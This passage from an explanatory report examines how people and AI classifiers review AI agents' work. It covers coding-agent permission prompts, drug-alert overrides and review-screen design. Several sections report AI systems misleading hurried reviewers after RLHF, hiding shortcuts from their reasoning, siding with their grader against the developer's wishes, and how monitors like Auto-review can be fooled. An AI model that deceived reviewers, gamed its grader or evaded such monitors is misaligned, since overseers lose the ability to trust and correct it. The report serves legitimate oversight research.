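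The team also connected its method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tested it on five research tasks, each with a known problem. In one, the agent had to pick the best version of a classifier. The highest-scoring version reached 75%, compared with 72% for the original, but its training data included altered copies of eight validation examples. Without the added review, Codex recommended this version and reported an improvement. With the review, Codex traced where the extra data came from, told the user about the leak and kept the original.

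The review brought the key problem to the user's attention in all five tasks, while Codex alone did so in none. But each comparison used only one run with the review and one without, and every task had a problem, so the trial could not show how often the review would interrupt users unnecessarily.

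## Records from working systems: permission prompts, code review and medical alerts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running most commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) had reported 93%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work.

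Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approves certain shell commands. Such a rule can be as narrow as allowing only a code formatter, but 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. This is nearly as permissive, since a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. If these are shares of the same users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

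### What an approval rate can show

A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Suppose five of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the prompts, close to the 100% approved by someone who accepts every prompt without reading it. A reviewer who approves 97% has rejected 30 prompts, which might include all five dangerous ones or none.

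The rejected plans show that users are willing to push back, but not that they read plans more carefully than commands. A user can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, but they would usually have little reason to reject a command that lists files. Comparing the two rejection rates properly would require knowing how many plans and commands deserved rejection.

New users let Claude Code run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the difference as small. Some users therefore seem to have switched from approving steps to watching for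 trouble, a task that people in the vigilance experiments soon got worse at.

### One dangerous command per session

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also ran its *classifier*, a second AI model that decides whether to allow an action, on the same commands.

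The published overlap between the two gives the full breakdown.

| | Tester caught it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate by just 0.6 percentage points. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

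Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits the vigilance experiments, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The company was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to remove the prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a deleted database wouldn't have harmed them. Developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk, although they might also trust a familiar agent more. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the study whether catching one makes someone more alert. Still, people would have to do more than six times as well in their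 own work to match the classifier.

Records of real use suggest the same but are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose which mode to use, perhaps according to the task. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall.

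### What replaced the prompts

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in *auto mode*, in which the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. People who had already chosen another default could keep it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

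In the version Anthropic described in March, the agent could read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the user could inspect the edits later. The classifier reviewed riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, in two stages. A fast first stage erred towards blocking and flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reasoned about the flagged actions, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% of harmless actions but let more dangerous actions through.

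The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that they could not sway the classifier toward approving something. Human raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment could also be swayed by an AI's explanations.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets manual prompts again only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Low precision is therefore tolerable, because after a wrongful block the agent can usually try again without interrupting the user. If one in 1,000 actions were dangerous, a classifier that blocked 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the others would have a precision of about 18%. That is below the 21% needed in the earlier example, where a developer had to read every warning.

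The classifier does worse on mistakes that agents have made in real work. In March it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. A user who read a permission prompt could have refused any action they had not agreed to.

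Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The total number let through also depends on how much more work people give the agent. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. In the tester study, manual approval let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%. At those rates, agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under auto mode before it let through more in total than manual approval.

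Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the systems customers or colleagues use. At Adobe and the robotics company Nuro, engineers let Claude work in auto mode and then review the finished code changes.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands but cannot, for instance, reach the internet. Users previously had to approve each action that went outside the sandbox. Some avoided this by writing broad rules that approved commands automatically, and a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with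 no restrictions.

With Auto-review, a separate AI agent decides on these requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
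| Auto-review refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. Auto-review approved 99% of the requests it reviewed, a larger share than Claude Code's users did. Boredom is not a plausible explanation for an automated reviewer's approvals, so this is another reason not to infer inattention from an approval rate.

In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions, such as by deleting something it could not restore. This figure can't be compared directly with the 89% for Claude Code's classifier because the companies used different cases. The results also don't show that Auto-review is better than a human reviewer, because OpenAI did not report how many of its cases people would have caught.

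Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and that testers misled it. It does not review what the agent does inside the sandbox, and an agent that hid its intentions could make a harmful request look routine. Code review is still needed to find errors such as a program that ignores refunds when it adds up a customer's charges. Auto-review would let that program through because writing it breaks no permission rule.

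### OpenAI's code reviewer in daily use

By October 2025, OpenAI's AI code reviewer was checking more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company before developers merged them into the main code. The company put precision ahead of catch rate because people bypass tools that raise too many false alarms.

When an earlier review model saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Letting it read the rest of the project and run code improved both precision and catch rate.

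Trębacz and colleagues report that code authors within OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share is 46% for changes written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. These figures are only a rough guide to precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or make a needless change to satisfy a wrong one. If precision were 52.7%, checking a comment took five minutes and a false alarm wasted another ten, the comments would save time overall as long as a correct one saved more than about 18 minutes.

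The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes Codex wrote on its own. The other 64% get a clean review, and nobody knows how many errors they contain. Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance "a serious risk", because teams could start treating a clean review as proof that the code is safe. They report that merged code needed later bug fixes less often, which is encouraging, but they give no figures.

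The reviewer also seems to be weaker on code written by Codex, which is the code that most needs checking. In a test on problems that people had already confirmed, it found a smaller share of those in Codex-written code than in human-written code. This may be partly because the reviewer shares blind spots with Codex, but the problems in the two kinds of code may also differ in difficulty.

### Shortcuts that developers describe

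Developers still have to decide how much of an agent's work to read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about this decision in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers rarely watched their agents work. They put more effort into setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan and reviewing the result. Several preferred to settle the design early because changing a plan is easier than changing finished code. This may help explain why Claude Code's users reject so many plans, since objecting to a plan can spare them a long review later.

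When reviewing the result, many developers treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One said of the steps between the plan and the result, "I don't care what it does". This works only if the agent follows the plan. Given the tendency that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in agents' final reports, a developer who compares the report with the plan could feel reassured in the very cases where the agent didn't follow it.

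Others relied on tests because test results are quicker to read than code. Several acknowledged that this approach is only as good as the tests. One wanted people to take full responsibility for writing or checking the tests, so that nobody would need to read the code. Such a system would have missed the silent errors in *Looks Fine to Me* unless someone had written better tests.

Developers also commonly skimmed function names, summaries of changes or the agent's stated reasons. One had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. A diagram can show that a component is missing, but the same agent wrote the code and drew the diagram, so both may contain the same misunderstanding.

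Developers trusted agents most in the areas they knew least about. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said. Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if both tend to make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work rather than laziness. The developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read every line of code that colleagues would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The models that account for the effort of checking support much the same approach, but applying them also requires knowing how often each shortcut fails, which interviews cannot measure. These developers also gave their agents fairly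 small tasks, and a quick skim is likely to miss more when an agent has worked for hours.

Developers also found repeated review a burden. After an agent fixed one problem, they felt they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else. If a review takes 15 minutes and the agent needs two rounds of fixes, the developer spends 45 minutes reviewing. Reliably showing what had changed since the last review would avoid much of the rereading.

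### Why doctors override drug alerts

Hospitals have decades of experience with warnings that people dismiss. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may interrupt with an alert that the patient is allergic to it, already takes it, or takes something that interacts with it. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert.

Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts in the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports an average override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts.

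Many of these overrides were good decisions. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists and other experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides to be appropriate. For drug interactions the range was 0% to 95%, so readers can learn almost nothing from an override rate alone about how well doctors are responding. Patient outcomes would be more informative, but only five of the 44 studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues measured them.

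*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant drug interaction alerts. Doctors accepted 40% of the remaining alerts. The researchers then examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. They judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate, but the others exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

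The software's records can also be misleading about whether an alert worked. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may override an alert and then order a heart test because of it. The log shows a dismissed warning even though the warning worked. Records can also make an overridden alert look accepted. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, many doctors cancelled an order after an alert and later placed it again, so the study counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

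### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

If too many poor alerts make doctors ignore the good ones, removing the poor ones should help. A Baltimore hospital tried this in January 2014 by switching off drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and keeping the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the five months before and after the change.

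| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drug orders | 241,915 | 245,757 |
| Orders that set off an alert | 61,923 (25.6%) | 39,254 (16.0%) |
| Orders cancelled after an alert | 3,249 | 2,884 |
| Share of orders with alerts that doctors cancelled | 5.3% | 7.4% |

The acceptance rate rose, but doctors cancelled 365 fewer orders. The hospital avoided about 62 interruptions for each lost cancellation. If an alert takes ten seconds to dismiss, that saved about ten minutes of doctors' time per lost cancellation. Whether this was a good trade depends on how many of those 365 orders were dangerous, which the study did not measure.

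The higher rate doesn't show that doctors paid more attention, either. They may always have accepted severe alerts more often than intermediate ones, so removing the intermediate ones could raise the average without changing anyone's behavior. Alerts about duplicate drugs and allergies are a better test because the hospital had not changed them. Among orders with a single alert, acceptance stayed at 7.7% for duplicates and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergies.

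In 2015, a Boston hospital replaced its own prescribing software, which it had refined over two decades, with a commercial system. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) reports that interruptive interaction alerts rose from about two to 11 per 100 orders, while acceptance of medium-severity alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. An increase in less important alerts cannot fully explain the drop, because acceptance also fell for identical pairs of drugs. For alerts about prescribing the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole, it fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

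The hospital then hid the least severe alerts unless a doctor asked to see them, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for medium ones. These figures compare alerts of the same severity before and after the change, so they are better evidence than Baltimore's overall rate that fewer alerts can improve attention. But acceptance of medium-severity alerts recovered only about a tenth of its earlier drop. The published rates imply that doctors had accepted roughly 5% of the least severe alerts, so the total number of accepted alerts probably fell here too.

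Wright and colleagues think the way the new system presented its alerts did more damage than the number of alerts. The old software showed alerts as soon as doctors selected a drug, whereas the new one showed them only when doctors were signing the order, after they had done most of the work. The old software also required a reason for overriding a medium-severity alert and blocked orders for the most dangerous drug combinations. In the new one, doctors could dismiss a whole batch of alerts with a single click, and severe alerts differed from minor ones only in colour, icon and label. The dangerous prompts in Anthropic's tester study stood out even less, because only their text differed from that of routine prompts.

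## Training experiments: what models learn from reviewers with little time

Approving an AI's answer can change its later answers, whereas overriding a drug alert usually leaves the software unchanged. Developers adjust language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends on a hurried reviewer's approval, training favours answers that pass a quick check, including those with errors the check can't expose, even if no one intends it.

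### How approval selects errors

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, 16% contain an obvious error and 4% contain a hidden one. In a quick check, reviewers approve every right answer and catch 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the hidden ones. After each round, the developer trains the model until its new answers have the same mix as the approved ones.

| | Right | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Hidden share of all errors | Catch rate |
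|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 16% | 4% | 20% | 68% |
| After round 1 | 92.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 50% | 50% |
| After round 2 | 96.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 80% | 32% |
| After round 3 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 94% | 24% |

Training clearly helped, cutting the error rate from 20% to 2.6%. But the reviewers' catch rate fell by almost two thirds from 68%, even though they checked just as carefully. By the end, they would find 62 of the 265 errors in 10,000 answers. A manager who still assumed a catch rate of 68% would estimate that there were only 92 errors in total.

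The outcome is much worse on questions the model cannot answer. If 80% of its answers contain obvious errors and the other 20% hidden ones, three rounds raise the approval rate from 32% to 76%, but every answer is still wrong. Hidden errors can also displace right answers if reviewers find the right ones hard to follow. If reviewers in the first example approved only 60% of right answers, hidden errors would grow from 4% to 10.5% of all answers in three rounds.

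Real training gradually changes how likely a model is to give each answer, and it can produce errors that no earlier answer contained. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### An experiment with hurried reviewers

Developers rarely have enough people to score every answer during training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they collect a limited number of human judgments and train a second model, the *reward model*, to imitate them. The reward model then scores the answers, reproducing any weaknesses it learned from the human judgments.

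Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training models with RLHF affects reviewers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

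The researchers tried two reward models for the story questions. One was trained on judgments of similar arguments, and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

| | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | Reviewers' error rate, before and after |
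|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly became more accurate. With the task-specific reward, reviewers did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers. They used the full three minutes on stories and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they were not making less effort. After training, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the reviewers' own tests. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

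### What a re-examination found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code and found serious problems. The reward models for the story questions were not given the stories, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The model in training was given such short versions of the stories that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them. This is close to the worst case in the selection example, where the model has no right answers to offer.

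When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer setup but cut the stories as before, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy did not recur, so that result seems fragile in other ways too. They reran only the general-reward version and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would still approve more of the remaining wrong answers after the corrected training.

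*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Many reviewers are in that position. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most adults around 15 minutes to read, and the reviewers had three minutes. But this reason doesn't explain why the model in training could not read the story either. The researchers say that training software commonly cuts texts short and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones.

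The programming result has held up better, although about 30% of the problem descriptions were also cut short. The critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that effect. They accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, but they object that this experiment provides little evidence about how strong those incentives are in ordinary training.

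### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Reviewers who read an agent's trace depend on the agent mentioning what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

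If those features track the number of shortcuts, shortcuts rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end, and silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall in disclosure, though not necessarily the rise in shortcuts. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

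### Models that side with their grader

A model trained for long enough may come to act on what it expects its *grader*, the automated process that scores it, to reward. This is hard to detect while the grader rewards what the developer wants, because aiming to satisfy either one leads to the same behavior. To separate the two goals, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

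They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run with no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version mostly did what it had learned the grader would reward, even when its developer's leadership wanted the opposite. In 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely, on average, to follow the grader's preferred style during training. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and models with safety training may behave differently.

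A reviewer who read only the model's reasoning would have missed some cases. In tests designed to reveal this tendency, the o3 versions reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of attempts but acted to please it in 39–42%. In at least 7% of attempts, they acted to please the grader without mentioning it in their reasoning.

This study used an automated grader. If a developer trained a model on users' clicks, the users would become part of the grading process, and a model with this tendency would act to win their approval even when that conflicted with their interests. The study didn't test that case.

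### Training solutions that are easy to check

Developers can also train models to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on grade-school maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Although no reviewer influenced the reward, the solutions became hard to follow. The model solved each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many mistakes judging such solutions as they did judging solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

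The researchers then added a much smaller model, the *verifier*, built with about a thousandth of the computing power. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. The larger model, the *prover*, then trained in two roles. It earned the most reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier also trained on those wrong solutions, which made it harder to fool.

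The ideal result would have two properties, which real models only approximate. *Completeness* means the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could produce.

By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

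Whether greater legibility is worth the lower accuracy depends on how much of the work people check. Suppose a model trained only for correctness is wrong 20% of the time, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the work they check. A more legible model is wrong 30% of the time, but reviewers catch 85% of the errors in the work they check.

| Share of solutions checked | Errors left, correctness only | Errors left, legible |
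|---|---|---|
| All | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| One in eight | 18.3% | 26.8% |

With these invented figures, the legible model leaves fewer errors only if reviewers check more than 87% of its solutions. Reviewers also judged legible solutions faster, so they could check more of them, but a reviewer who can check only a small part of the output needs accuracy more than legibility.

Using a second model might avoid the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training one model purely for correctness and another to translate its solutions into an easily checked form. The translation need not describe how the first model found the answer. Fok and Weld's argument about verification implies that this matters little as long as the reader can confirm the answer is right.

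Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of maths problems, and their training method required the correct answers. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler from round to round, and people caught fewer of them, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Such a model could supply realistic seeded errors, but it also shows how readily training can produce errors that people miss.

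### Debate as a training reward

Developers have no answer key for many tasks, and debate offers another source of evidence during training, apart from its use with human judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style maths problems with a weaker AI as the judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether its answer was correct, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. In the debate version, the model being trained also acted as a critic that attacked the solution and earned the remaining share of the votes. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

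| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The more important result in practice is that accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer with a critic than with the judge alone, where it fell while the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so could stop training at the right moment only by luck.

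The judge in the ordinary version stayed the same, but its checks became more superficial as the solutions changed. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Training on approval may therefore affect how thoroughly reviewers check, as well as which errors they face.

Two plausible ideas for a review screen failed. When the model was asked for short numbered steps, results peaked lower and then declined rapidly. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the model exploited the judge's weaknesses even faster.

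In debate, the critic won almost every time by writing at length when it had no word limit, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it rarely did so late in training, because it received more reward for objecting. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

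A critic needs to know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems without training them. Debate helped in three pairs, where judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided most of the benefit, so longer debates may not be worthwhile.

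### When a tested display stops working

Teams normally test a review screen on errors from their current model. If the developer then trains the model on approvals given through that screen, the errors the screen exposes become rarer, and those it misses make up a larger share of the remainder. In the selection example, the catch rate fell from 68% to 24% with the same reviewers and the same check. Training can also make a display less informative. If users approve work more readily when an agent lists few assumptions, training on their approvals would favour short lists, whether or not the agent assumed less.

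None of these experiments trained a model on approvals from a real review screen, so this is still a prediction. But Chandna and colleagues note that training on user feedback has already given production systems an incentive to mislead.

Training for checkability is a reasonable answer to this concern, but the successful experiments did not reward quick approval alone. Kirchner's team had an answer key, and Kenton's had a critic with a stake in finding errors. A company that trains on its users' approvals could add slower checks instead. Suppose an approval is worth one point and a rejection nothing, and specialists thoroughly examine a random 10% of answers. An answer with a hidden error passes a quick check 80% of the time, so if specialists find every error and each one costs K points, its expected reward is

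0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × K.

This falls to zero when K is 7.2. With a larger penalty, the model would do better to answer "I don't know", as long as that answer carries no penalty. The specialists must also choose which answers to examine unpredictably, since a model that could predict their choices could earn full reward by being careful only with those answers.

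## Building and testing a review screen: a worked example

The reviewer from the opening example has ten minutes to review an agent's report with 40 claims, four of them wrong. The findings so far suggest a design for the review screen, although nobody has tested all of its features together. Software prepares everything in advance so that the reviewer can spend the ten minutes judging the claims.

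| What the reviewer does | First 20 reports | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the lists of requirements, assumptions and gaps | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Judges top-ranked claims, 30 seconds each | 3 minutes (6 claims) | 5 minutes (10 claims) |
| Judges randomly chosen claims, 30 seconds each | 4 minutes (8 claims) | 2 minutes (4 claims) |
| Opens the source behind one disputed claim | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

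Thirty seconds per claim is the least certain number in this plan. The fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind experiment took about four minutes per sentence, and people using U-Lens took 2.7 minutes per check. At those speeds, the seven minutes for judging claims would cover two or three of them. The people in those studies often had to search for evidence or write notes, which this screen mostly avoids, but a team should time real checks before relying on the plan. When the passage on the screen isn't enough to judge a claim, the reviewer marks it "can't tell" and moves on.

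### Splitting and ranking the claims

A sentence such as "The trial enrolled 312 patients and cut relapses by a fifth" contains two claims, and a reviewer who confirms the number of patients may feel they have checked the whole sentence. One participant in Mei and colleagues' study realised that a single sentence about a legal career raised three questions: which city, what kind of workplace, and how many firms.

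Splitting a text into separate claims can also hide inconsistencies between them. Another reader noticed that a text described an object as observed in 1054 and later as first detected in 1968. The screen should therefore split the claims but show each one in its original sentence, with a link to any other claim about the same fact. The evidence for splitting comes from interviews and an 18-person study of complete screens, so it is a reasonable guess but hasn't been proven to work.

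The software then ranks the claims by how much expected loss a minute of checking each one would avoid, as in the models that account for the time checking takes. This method is sound, but its inputs are rough. The person who ordered the report can mark the claims their decision depends on, which gives a crude estimate of the loss if a claim is wrong. A separate checker should estimate the chance of error, since the agent that wrote the report may be overconfident.

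### Source passages and automatic quotation checks

Each claim appears next to the exact passage the agent relied on, with the sentences before and after it. This is the best-supported design choice on the screen, since quoted evidence improved people's judgments in the DeepMind experiment.

AI reviewers also benefit when evidence is easy to find. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) falsified half of the claims in research reports written by agents and had other AI models look for the false ones. When checking one agent's records, only three of six auditors noticed that a report gave a coverage figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. The summary they needed only pointed to another file that held the true value.

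Software should confirm that every quotation appears in its source, which takes no reviewer time. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in modern fiction, did this by searching the full King James Bible for four-word fragments of each quotation. Matching a fragment helps locate a passage but doesn't confirm that the whole quotation is accurate. If a source says a drug "was not associated with a lower risk of death" and the agent's quotation drops the "not", the fragment "a lower risk of" still matches. The screen should require the whole quotation to match, ignoring only spacing and line breaks.

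A failed match doesn't prove that the agent invented anything. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. Re-reading the reference lists from their source files reduced the figure to about 0.14%, because the original software had extracted and classified citations badly. The label should therefore read "not matched", and the software should try another copy of the source before involving the reviewer.

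A perfect match doesn't prove much either, because a real source may not properly support the statement citing it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier manual checks of scientific papers, which found errors of this kind in 25.4% of quotations and citations, and major ones in 11.9%. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) checks student dissertations in stages. It confirms that each reference exists and that details such as the year match, then compares the cited passage with the claim for a sample of references, favouring those behind the central claims. In a small pilot, Google's Gemini caught nine of ten invented references in the existence check, missing one whose title closely resembled a real publication's.

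The screen can automate the early stages and leave the reviewer to compare the source with the claim. A tick for a matched quotation should be labelled "quotation found", not "verified", because the agent may have quoted selectively.

### What the agent assumed, and what it did not find

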